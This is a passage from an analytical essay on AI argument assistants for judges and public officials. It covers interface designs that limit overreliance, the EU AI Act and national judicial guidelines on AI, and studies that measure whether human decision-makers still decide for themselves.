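Someone could object that a ranked list is still a recommendation, because the user will simply take the top item. Yin and colleagues answer that the ranking expresses the system's preferences given the evidence and is not a final decision, but a recommendation is not a final decision either. Miller's 2023 paper counts ranked lists as a form of recommendation. It also warns that showing probabilities may make people fixate on the most likely option, and suggests that a system might withhold them.

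The objection is even stronger in law, where many questions have only two answers, such as whether an application is admissible. When a program ranks two outcomes, it picks one unless they tie. The official may also see the arguments for the other outcome, which is better than seeing only the answer, but she still knows which one the program ranked higher.

A ranking does less harm when there are many options and it only determines which ones the user sees first. A lawyer choosing among twelve possible grounds of appeal needs some order to read them in. When the decision is between two outcomes, an argument assistant loses very little by dropping the ranking. It can show the arguments in a fixed or random order and report which of them the result depends on. Developers could still test the calculations behind the display against the principles that Yin and colleagues propose.

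### Deciding before seeing the system's view

An agency that insists on showing a recommendation can at least ask the official to read the file and enter a provisional outcome, with her main reason, before she sees it. Miller discusses experiments in which this and similar designs slightly reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed the system less often when it was wrong. The participants liked these designs least. Miller objects that this approach only delays the recommendation, and the system still explains only its own answer.

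The provisional decision is more valuable if the assistant then argues against it. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. An official could work the same way. If she entered "inadmissible, because a parent can still fill in a form", the assistant would show her the strongest arguments for the applicant and the premises her own reason depends on.

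It should do this whatever she enters. Miller also mentions a design in which the system intervenes only when its conclusion differs from the user's by more than some threshold. This saves time, but users would soon learn that no warning means the system's conclusion is close to theirs, so the system would in effect recommend an outcome in every case.

Deciding first also has a drawback, because people become attached to what they have written. A judge who has typed "inadmissible" may treat the arguments for the applicant as obstacles. Instead of an outcome, the form could ask which way the judge leans and what the main weakness of that position is, which might make it easier for the judge to change their mind. This change to the form would be easy to test.

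### Time and attention

All of these controls require work from the expert. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, says that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that users may prefer simple recommendations. It says the effort is worthwhile in fields such as medicine and law if the decision-maker has time to explore the options.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, measured the time. In an online experiment with 375 people in Germany, participants estimated how likely it was that a stranger earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against took 52 seconds per estimate on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who worked without AI. Only 63% of the people with this option opened the evidence in every round, although there were just four rounds and good estimates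 earned money. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a similar approach in which, as Kornowicz reports, decisions took no longer. (The two experiments also disagree about whether it improves decisions.)

Neither experiment involved reading legal arguments, which takes far longer than looking at a bar chart. Suppose an official needs ten seconds to read and consider each argument. A graph of seven arguments would take her a little over a minute, or 70 minutes for sixty files. The largest graph in ArgLLM-App has 73 arguments and would take 12 minutes per file, or 12 hours for all sixty, and she would stop reading long before then.

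Vasileiou and colleagues list it as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments saves the expert any time compared with working alone. The answer probably depends on how selective the assistant is. It could first show the two or three arguments that would change the result and keep the rest one click away. But that gives the software more influence over what the expert considers, and she may not notice if it picks the wrong ones.

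### Steering the graph to a chosen conclusion

An official can use the controls meant for correcting the argument to manipulate it. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, study how to find changes in base scores that would put the outcomes in a desired order, if possible with little change overall. They intend this to help people contest a result. A rejected loan applicant, for example, could find out which scores would have to change for the bank to accept him. But an official who has already made up her mind could use the same information to choose which scores to change.

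If she can edit every score, she can put the outcomes in any order by giving them the scores she wants and setting all other scores to zero. Kampik and colleagues also tested a search program on random graphs of 59 to 104 arguments. When it could change all the scores, it succeeded on all but one graph, and a longer search succeeded on that one too. The search was often harder when the program could change only some of the scores. An agency could therefore lock certain scores, such as those of binding precedents, though this would also prevent an honest official from correcting them.

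The expert can also change the result without the sliders, by repeating an argument. In the example of the late application, the claim stood at 0.6 before the letter arrived. If she enters a second, slightly reworded copy of the objection about filling in a form, the two copies combine to 0.84 and the claim drops to 0.48. Software could flag arguments with nearly the same meaning, but it can't always tell a repetition from an independent reason.

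The user can also change a claim's strength in the settings of ArgLLM-App, by choosing among three methods of calculating it. For a claim that starts at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.8 and two attackers at 0.5 each, the DF-QuAD method gives a strength of 0.525. The quadratic energy method, which adds the attackers together, gives 0.48. An agency should fix the method in advance, since a user who can switch methods could pick the one that gives the result she wants.

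Most steering will be less deliberate than this. An official who expects to reject the application sees 0.6, suspects a mistake and looks for it. After she corrects one, the result is 0.46, which looks right to her, so she stops. Each step was honest, but she would not have searched as hard if the first number had been 0.46. A simple remedy is for the assistant to show the strongest remaining objection after every edit, whichever way the edit moved the result.

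Yin and colleagues acknowledge that users may enter misleading or poor evidence, on purpose or by accident. They suggest restricting who may contribute and giving less weight to less trusted sources. These measures could keep a litigant from adding many weak arguments to the graph, but they would not stop a judge from entering misleading or poor evidence, because the judge has every permission and the system is supposed to serve the judge's judgment.

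For a judge, a record is the better safeguard. Miller wants the system to store the decision, the evidence on both sides and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, including anything the expert knew that the software did not. A court could add the original graph and a log of every edit, with a short reason for each. Judges can already decide first and find their reasons later, and a log won't stop them. But if a judge reached her result by raising a single precedent from 0.8 to 0.89, the losing side could point to that edit on appeal and demand an explanation.

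## Rules that reserve the decision for a person

Legislatures and courts have begun to regulate what a judge may leave to software. They agree that a person must decide the case, but disagree about how much of the preparatory work that person must also do. An argument assistant does this kind of work, so the same tool can be allowed in one country and forbidden in another.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers and users of systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. An argument assistant for judges fits this entry even if it never proposes an outcome, because finding the arguments on each side is research and interpretation.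 Another entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, so an assistant for the official with the late application would probably be high-risk too. Neither entry mentions a law firm that uses an assistant to prepare its own case.

The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, exclude purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments or helping court staff communicate. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A vendor would have a weak case for claiming that an argument assistant only prepares for the judge's assessment, because the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and an argument assistant is of little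 use to a judge if its arguments can never change her mind.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. The article mentions this bias particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, so the requirement applies to an assistant that only informs. Under Article 26, the court or agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

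Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because a judge can know about the bias and still agree with whatever she reads first. A court might try to comply with an hour of training and a warning on the screen. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading that requires the maker to test whether people notice the system's errors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU's legislators revised in 2026, moves the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Oisin Suttle, who ran the persuadability tests with Lillis, suggests in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* that the high-risk classification might somewhat restrain the spread of judicial AI in Europe. Until the duties apply, most of the restraint will have to come from national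 law and the courts' own guidelines.

### National guidelines for judges

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises individual judges, and its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets conditions for the tools that the courts adopt. In Quebec, the chief judges of four levels of court signed a shared set of guidelines on 31 August 2026, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The advice to Irish judges appears in the Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI 'red flags' for judges*.

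| | Acceptable | Discouraged or barred | An assistant that argues both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative work; pilots have also tried chronologies and document analysis | Deciding outcomes; displacing the judge's reasoning; research she cannot verify; legal analysis by public chatbots | Probably permissible as an approved tool |
| Quebec | Language corrections, chronologies, strictly descriptive summaries, searches within a given document | Legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence, deciding outcomes, writing reasons | Ruled out, unless it only reports the parties' own arguments |
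| Ireland | Speeches, administrative and routine tasks | Legal analysis; research the judge cannot verify | Not recommended with a public tool |

The English guidance advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis because they "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That describes the chatbots of October 2025, and better models could make it obsolete. The position statement sets a rule that applies however good the models are. AI must not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, her assessment of the evidence or her discretion, as Scottish Legal News reports in *Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). The courts could probably approve an assistant that shows arguments for both sides, because it does not determine the outcome, and whether it displaces the judge's reasoning depends on what she does after reading them.

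A steering group examines each new product or use for legal, ethical and security problems. Approved tools must keep their data in the UK and work without web access, so an argument assistant would need its own collection of statutes and judgments, which would also make invented cases easier to catch. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement as requiring the responsible judge to have "reviewed, verified and approved" every output used in judicial work. The judge must also read the underlying documents herself. But she has no general duty to describe how she prepared a judgment, so a litigant might never learn that an assistant had supplied the winning argument.

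The Quebec courts went further. Their guidelines list substantive legal reasoning among the uses of AI that are "not recommended", along with analysing facts, assessing evidence and drafting reasons. Under the next clause, a judge "must not" use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or the relevance of facts, or formulate the reasons. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reported a limit on replacing the judge. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, told her readers that judges may not use the tools for legal reasoning at all. Her account fits the spirit of the guidelines better than their legal force, because the courts call the whole document recommendations, both in its preamble and in their press release,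 *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026).

An argument assistant would violate the firmer clause, because writing a legal argument requires judging which facts are relevant. The Quebec courts distinguish descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, from normative selection, which picks out what is relevant, decisive or credible. Software may help with description, but only the judge may make normative selections. In the case of the sick child, an assistant could report that the hospital letter gives a discharge date two weeks before the deadline, but not that this undermines the parent's excuse.

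The assistant could still list the parties' arguments, each with a link to the page where it appears. If the agency's brief attacks the argument from precedent, the assistant could presumably record that attack too. But it could not suggest a reply that neither side had thought of, which is the most useful thing such a tool can do. The judge would also have to remove confidential and identifying details before submitting anything, and she is not allowed to submit draft judgments or her notes on a current case.

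Quebec's courts advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. If an assistant finds an argument for the parent that nobody made at the hearing, and the judge adopts it without telling the parties, the agency has no chance to reply. Any court that allows an argument assistant should require judges to put such arguments to both sides before ruling.

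An annex to the Quebec courts' AI guidelines takes judges through eight steps, though it is optional and the courts state that it has no normative force. In one step, the judge asks whether she formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This resembles the designs in which an official commits to a provisional view first. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger is a little harsh when he complains, in *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), that the courts list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. *The use of artificial intelligence in the administration of justice* (2026) also proposes a series of questions for judges, derived from the ethical principles of their office.

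The Irish advice concerns public tools, so it leaves open what judges may do with a system built for courts. India's Supreme Court published draft rules for comment in June 2026, listing the circumstances in which courts may and may not use AI. Gujarat Samachar's report gives the main restriction in its headline, *Judgments and orders cannot be given solely based on AI information*. An argument assistant would seem to satisfy this restriction easily, because the judge still has to choose between the arguments. But because of the word "solely", a judge who pastes in a model's ruling and adds one paragraph of her own could also claim to satisfy it.

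In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria gives a different reason for keeping AI out of judgments. Its guidelines, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes in *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, state that courts do not use AI to prepare reasons because it does not engage in a reasoning process. This reason will become harder to defend every year, since language models now solve famous open problems in mathematics. A better reason is that the losing party is entitled to a decision from someone who is accountable for it, which remains true however well the software reasons.

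### Signing, reviewing and reasoning

A rule that only requires a person to be formally responsible for a decision does not distinguish between three levels of involvement. An official can sign a rejection without reading it. She can read the assistant's draft, check the dates against the hospital letter and approve the result. Or she can decide for herself whether a sick child excuses a parent, and be ready to explain her decision to him.

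In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a US federal court considered a lawsuit alleging that a state judge had handed a ruling in the plaintiff's case entirely to AI. Tom's Hardware describes the lawsuit in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. American judges are normally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, even mistaken or malicious ones. Phillips, the plaintiff, argued that a ruling made without any human judgment was not a judicial act, and that the judge had exceeded her jurisdiction by delegating it.

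Judge Gloria Navarro of the District of Nevada rejected both arguments. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking, among other things, whether judges normally do it, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the judge acted in an official capacity. Issuing a decision in a pending case easily meets these criteria. Navarro did not decide whether the judge had used AI, or whether the law would have allowed it.

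The ruling on immunity seems right. If an allegation of AI use were enough to defeat immunity, every disappointed litigant could make one. Litigants can also still appeal in the usual way. But the test for immunity depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not on how she reached the result, so her signature is enough to meet it.

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, has built a service around human review. Its chief technology officer, quoted by Suttle, said the concept "is to let the AI lead", with a human "to review and validate" the output. A reviewer can help a great deal by looking up every citation, comparing the facts with the file and sending back a draft that ignores a party's main point.

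She can also complete all those checks without deciding anything. No source settles whether "reasonable excuse" has a narrow or a wide reading, so she will find no error in a draft that adopts the narrow one. Even if she would have chosen the wide reading, she may approve the draft because it is defensible. In the 15 split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, a competent reviewer could probably have approved a ruling for either side. The outcome of a close case then depends on which draft the software produced.

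A tool that drafts tentative rulings for judges in Los Angeles raises the same problem but has an extra safeguard. Many Californian judges release a tentative ruling before the hearing so that the parties know what to argue against. The party that the draft goes against can attack it while the judge can still change it. This is an advantage over a private review if that party has a lawyer or can read the draft as a lawyer would. However, the judge still begins the hearing with a complete answer in front of her. The tool could instead write the best ruling for each side and leave her to choose which one to release, which would make it an argument assistant.

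The Quebec arbitration that ended with invented citations shows why it can matter who did the reasoning. The arbitrator dismissed a claim worth an estimated $1,225,000 because the notice of dispute had missed a 90-day limit. Quebec courts cannot annul an award because its reasons are wrong or unreasonable. In *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Cour supérieure du Québec repeated an earlier formula that even a surprising and legally fragile award stands. Courts can annul an award only on a closed list of grounds, which includes a breach of the arbitral procedure.

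The claimants objected to the 90-day limit and also argued that the arbitrator had breached the procedure by delegating part of his decision to generative AI. According to Ziegler and Cyr, the court accepted the argument about delegation. If an arbitrator owes the parties his own reasoning, he owes it even when he could lawfully have reached the same result without AI.

This case differs from the American service because the parties had not agreed to arbitration by software. The Cour supérieure du Québec describes arbitration as an expression of the parties' freedom of contract, and under their agreement these parties jointly picked a single arbitrator from a list of people. A business that signs up for arbitration led by AI has consented to it, and I see no strong objection to that between companies of similar size. Benefit applicants and criminal defendants have no such choice.

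The Quebec case also shows how hard it is to enforce a duty to reason. The false citations revealed that the arbitrator had delegated his reasoning. If he had checked the citations and replaced the false ones, he could have delegated just as much without anyone knowing. As models stop inventing cases, courts will lose their most obvious sign of delegation. A record of what the judge thought before opening the tool would help, but the only judiciary discussed here that suggests keeping one has made it optional.

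### How a supporting tool can shape the outcome

In June 2026, the UK government announced AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) connects the plan to record backlogs. Scottish Legal News's *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026) reports that the assistants are to work as "digital paralegals" that summarise documents, research precedents, manage files and identify cases that are ready for trial. The Ministry of Justice promises that the assistants will be tested in highly controlled settings and that AI will have no role in judicial decisions.

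That promise is hard to keep literally. If the assistant returns five precedents and the judge reads only those five, a sixth cannot affect her ruling. Identifying which cases are ready for trial does not decide guilt, but it does affect how long a defendant waits, perhaps in custody. The judiciary's own guidance also discourages using such an assistant for legal research when the judge cannot verify the results independently.

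The English and Quebec judiciaries both accept summaries by software under conditions. Quebec requires that a summary involve no normative selection, but to reduce a 300-page transcript to three pages, software has to leave out 99% of it, and it cannot choose sensibly without some standard of what matters. The condition may therefore be impossible to meet, except for short documents. A summary could even influence a judge more than an argument does. A judge who reads "the parent could still fill in a form" knows that somebody is trying to persuade her, but a summary that omits the parent's reason for staying at the hospital gives her no claim to dispute.

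In England, judges must read the documents even when they have a summary. A judge who reads them will catch the omission, but will also spend much of the time the summary was supposed to save. The Quebec courts acknowledge that checking can cancel out the apparent gains in efficiency.

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges, warns that readers can become "anchored" to a model's response and trust it without checking it, or accept an answer because it matches what they already believed (confirmation bias). An argument assistant carries both risks, because it has to put one argument first and may write one side better than the other. Lee also objects on constitutional grounds. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees anyone charged with an offence an independent tribunal, which means a judge free of outside influence, and she thinks it strange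 to involve a system in a judge's work when even its designers cannot explain its reasoning.

Her objection is strongest against a recommendation. An argument that links to its source is easier for a judge to assess on its merits, as judges have always done with arguments from advocates paid to influence them. The designers' ignorance still matters when the assistant leaves out an argument, because the judge cannot inspect what the model never produced.

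### The case for permitting such tools

Delay is an injustice, and it is common in courts. In May 2026, the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued that AI will let courts deliver justice faster and "at more proportionate cost" (*Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks AI must never displace human judging, but even he finds it valuable for managing information and summarising large volumes of material in complex cases (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

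Judges also get help from law clerks, who research cases, write memos and draft opinions, and this work shapes rulings. If influence were a sufficient reason for a ban, courts would have to ban clerks too. But a judge can ask a clerk why he left out a precedent and learn over a year where his work is weak, and the clerk's blind spots affect one courtroom, while a single model may serve hundreds. These differences justify testing and approval of models by the court system, but not treating a list of arguments as a delegated decision.

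A strict rule may also lead judges to hide their use of AI. Jaitley and colleagues found in their survey that many judges already use AI tools. Quebec's judges have no approved tool, so a judge who wants help has to remove names from the data and use a commercial product, or do without. Some will probably break the rule and not disclose it. The English system of approved tools seems safer, because the courts at least know which software their judges use and can test it.

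Parties without lawyers have the most to gain from an assistant that can suggest new arguments. A rule that allows it to summarise the filings but forbids new arguments favours whoever could afford good filings. If the parent of the sick child wrote two confused sentences and the agency sent six pages, a faithful summary of both will make the agency's case look stronger than it is. An assistant could supply the argument from precedent that a lawyer would have made for the parent, and the agency could then answer it.

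Rules could let a judge use a model's arguments and still reserve the decision for her. A court could permit the model to give arguments on both sides but forbid it to recommend an outcome. The court could also require the judge to show both parties any argument from the model that neither of them raised, and to write the part of the ruling that chooses between the competing readings without a draft from the model. This last requirement would be the hardest to enforce, and a judge could satisfy it by paraphrasing the argument she happened to read first.

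## Measuring whether the human still decides

To find out whether a judge made a decision herself, researchers have to compare it with what she would have decided without the software. The user tests of the Article 6 tool and GroundWork collected users' opinions, so they can't provide this comparison.

### Counting the switches

In the strict sense, an expert overrelies on a system only when she follows wrong advice and would have been right on her own. She underrelies when she rejects correct advice and keeps her own mistake. To measure both, researchers usually ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, 20 of which used this two-step procedure.

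Suppose a judge works through 100 files, each with two possible outcomes and an agreed right answer. In 25 files, she is right at first and the system is wrong. She switches to the system's answer in 10 of them, so her rate of overreliance is 10/25, or 40%. In another 50 files, she is wrong at first and the system is right. She switches in 30 of them, so she takes the correct advice 60% of the time and fails to take it 40% of the time. In the remaining 25 files, both are right from the start. Overall, the advice turns 30 wrong decisions into right ones and 10 right decisions into wrong ones, for a net gain of 20 correct decisions.

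Now suppose a colleague gives the same first answers but switches in different files.

| | The judge | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps a right answer for a wrong one | 10 of 25 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Swaps a wrong answer for a right one | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Total switches | 40 | 40 |
| Final answers that match the system's | 65 | 65 |
| Correct answers before and after | 50, then 70 | 50, then 50 |

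Both switch 40 times and end up agreeing with the system in 65 files. A court that tracked only switches or agreement would see no difference between them, although the colleague gained nothing from the advice. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 studies and warn that neither shows whether the reliance was justified.

Ten of the studies also define overreliance more broadly, as any final answer that matches wrong advice. A judge who would have made the same mistake without the system then counts as having relied on it. This overstates her rate of overreliance, and the overstatement grows as the cases get harder.

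Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the human still decides. The judge in the example gets 70 answers right, but she would have got 75 by copying the system every time, without deciding anything. An agency that cared only about correct outcomes might prefer that, so a test has to report overreliance separately from the number of correct decisions.

Such tests need many files. If the judge has only 25 chances to overrely, her true rate of doing so could lie anywhere between about 20% and 60%. More accurate systems require even more files, because she can overrely only when the system errs, which might be in just 2% of files. Researchers can create more chances by planting errors, provided these resemble the errors the system makes.

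A good test also needs a comparison group that reads each file twice without advice, since people sometimes change their minds on a second reading. In the two-step procedure, participants decide before seeing the system's output, which is one of the safeguards that Miller discusses. Officials who see the output before forming a view may therefore rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

### When there is no agreed answer

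None of this works for the dispute about the sick child, because nobody can say whether the narrow or the wide reading of "reasonable excuse" is correct. Researchers can instead vary something that should not affect the decision and measure how much the outcomes change. Suttle and Lillis did this with language models as judges, and the same design would work with people.

For example, 540 officials might decide the late application with the help of an argument assistant. Half of them, chosen at random, read the applicant's arguments first, and the other half read the agency's first. If 58% of the first group and 46% of the second accept the application, the order changed the acceptance rate by 12 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the order determined the decision of at least 12% of the officials. A study needs roughly 270 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably.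 Some countries could not spare that many judges, but a study could use fewer if each judge decided several files.

A second version would have a skilled writer polish one side while keeping the points on both sides the same. If acceptances rise when the applicant's side is the polished one, the officials are responding partly to the prose. The points must stay the same because an official who changes her mind after reading a new and relevant argument is using the assistant properly. Separating content from style is difficult, since better writing often makes a point clearer.

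The results would mean little without a baseline, because judges have always read one brief before the other and some advocates write better than others. The useful comparison is therefore between officials who use the assistant and officials who read the parties' own submissions in random order. Reducing a 12-point effect to five points would be an improvement, although the remaining effect would still be too large.

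A stable outcome can also be misleading. If the assistant leaves out the best argument for the wide reading, nearly every official may reject the application, whatever order the arguments appear in. Researchers could check for this by withholding one strong argument from half the officials and counting how many of them think of it themselves.

### Judges and risk scores

The longest record of judges working with algorithms comes from American criminal courts, where risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Studies of these courts show how professional judges respond to advice they are free to ignore, although the advice is a forecast rather than a legal argument.

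In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. The best evidence is a field trial (n = 1,891) of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. There was no significant change in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or were strict with people who would not have.

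Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign of overreliance in the literature and think this should ease fears of automation bias, but that may be too optimistic. Following a recommendation 70% of the time proves little, because the judges might have made most of those decisions anyway. The unchanged error rates are consistent with judges ignoring the score, but also with judges acting like the colleague in the example, who switched 40 times and ended with the same error rate.

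Another trial suggests that averages can hide such shifts. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Polk County, Iowa, in which the same score made some bail decisions more lenient and others harsher. These shifts did not correspond to any change in reoffending.

Judges depart from the advice in many cases, which is stronger evidence against blind obedience. Virginia introduced a risk score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. One study found that judges there were more lenient than the score advised with young defendants and harsher with black ones. The overall rate of imprisonment did not fall, and the score's influence declined over time. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a more recent analysis of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which judges who relied on the score imposed markedly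 less jail time. The two studies disagree about how much the score changed sentences, but both found signs of discrimination against black offenders.

Overruling the score can be the right decision. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some did better than the algorithm by using information it lacked. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but it suggests a court should ask which facts lead a judge to overrule the system, as well as how often she does it.

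Even counting mistakes is difficult, because researchers can observe whether a released defendant commits a crime but not whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released. Running an experiment can also affect how judges behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a score as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases come with a score. A judge who sees scores only occasionally might study them closely, then stop once every case has one.

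### Anchors, experts and drafts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, the pull of the first number or answer they saw. They also cite a study that used calculation errors in sentencing guidelines to look for anchoring in real sentences and found evidence consistent with it.

A draft ruling ought to be a strong anchor because it supplies an outcome, the reasons for it and the wording. However, no published experiment appears to have tested whether AI drafts anchor professional judges. The existing evidence concerns numerical anchors, other professionals or other kinds of work.

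Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to measuring whether the human still decides in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*. They recruited 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or law, including lawyers, law students and paralegals, though only 2.8% were judges. Participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant, so only the label varied.

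The measure was the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A lawyer who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 45% has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.25. Most participants (79%) relied more on their own estimates, giving the advice a weight below 0.5. They gave about 6% more weight to the algorithm than to the judge, but a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, did not differ significantly between the two.

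Participants' written opinions of algorithms often contradicted their behavior. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave them no weight. A court that asked its judges whether they trust a new tool would therefore learn little about how they use it. The weight of advice is also limited, because it measures how far people moved their estimates but not whether they should have.

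Expertise probably helps people reject wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. Both figures use the broad definition, so they include mistakes people would have made anyway, but a group without AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes. The difference between tutors and lay participants was no longer significant when written reasoning was the only explanation they saw, which is more worrying for an argument assistant. Perhaps a fluent justification reassures experts as much as anyone else. These results may not carry over to law, though, partly because judges have more practice than tutors at finding flaws in arguments.

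### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest trial of a language model among working judges took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants. For the trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

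The trial covered 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, whom the researchers assigned at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

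Targeted training increased judges' use of the tool. Those who received it logged in about 56 times and submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who had only the general course. The training also led them to use the tool more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open-ended legal questions, which the course had described as especially prone to invented answers.

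The main result is that courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, in a district with the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges had the tool and the targeted training. Court statistics exist only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare the three groups directly on this measure. Instead, they compared districts with more and fewer judges from the first wave of training, with only one year of data after that wave began. The result held up in a range of statistical checks.

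The size of the effect is still surprising. If the trained judges alone accounted for the 6.3%, each must have resolved about 31% more cases. The average participant decided 115 cases a month, so this would be about 36 extra cases a month from judges who sent the chatbot roughly five prompts a week. What a judge learns from one prompt can save time on later cases, but the chatbot alone seems unlikely to explain an increase this large. The course may also have made judges more efficient in other ways.

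Appeals did not increase. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that they fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate, but treat this result as only suggestive. It will take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these rulings.

Appeal rates can help detect a large number of bad decisions, but they can't show whether the judge or the model made them. The losing party doesn't see the chat log, so he appeals if he thinks he can win and can afford to, whether the judge worked out the reasons herself or pasted them in from the model. A model that writes convincing reasons could even reduce appeals by persuading people to accept decisions that no judge had thought through.

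The same problem affects the trial's test of quality. A GPT model compared rulings that each judge had written before and after the intervention, without being told which was which. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of pairs for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Its choices agreed with those of two Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that the rulings got no worse as documents. But a language model may well give higher ratings to prose that another language model has edited, and a well-written ruling may not contain the judge's own reasoning.

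The chat logs are better evidence of whether the judge still decides. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, she asked the model to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning or writing an order with little input from her. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair description of most prompts, but a fifth is a lot for a kind of request that judges should never make under Quebec's guidelines. The logs also don't record whether the judge rejected the suggested outcome or signed it within a minute.

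JudgeGPT's instructions describe it as a helpful legal assistant for all of a judge's work and do not require it to argue both sides. The trial could have tested an argument assistant by adding a fourth group of judges who used a version that always argued both sides.

### Arguments on both sides against a single recommendation

No published experiment in law appears to have compared an argument assistant with a system that recommends an outcome. The claim that judges decide more independently when they see arguments for both sides therefore rests on reasoning and on experiments from other fields.

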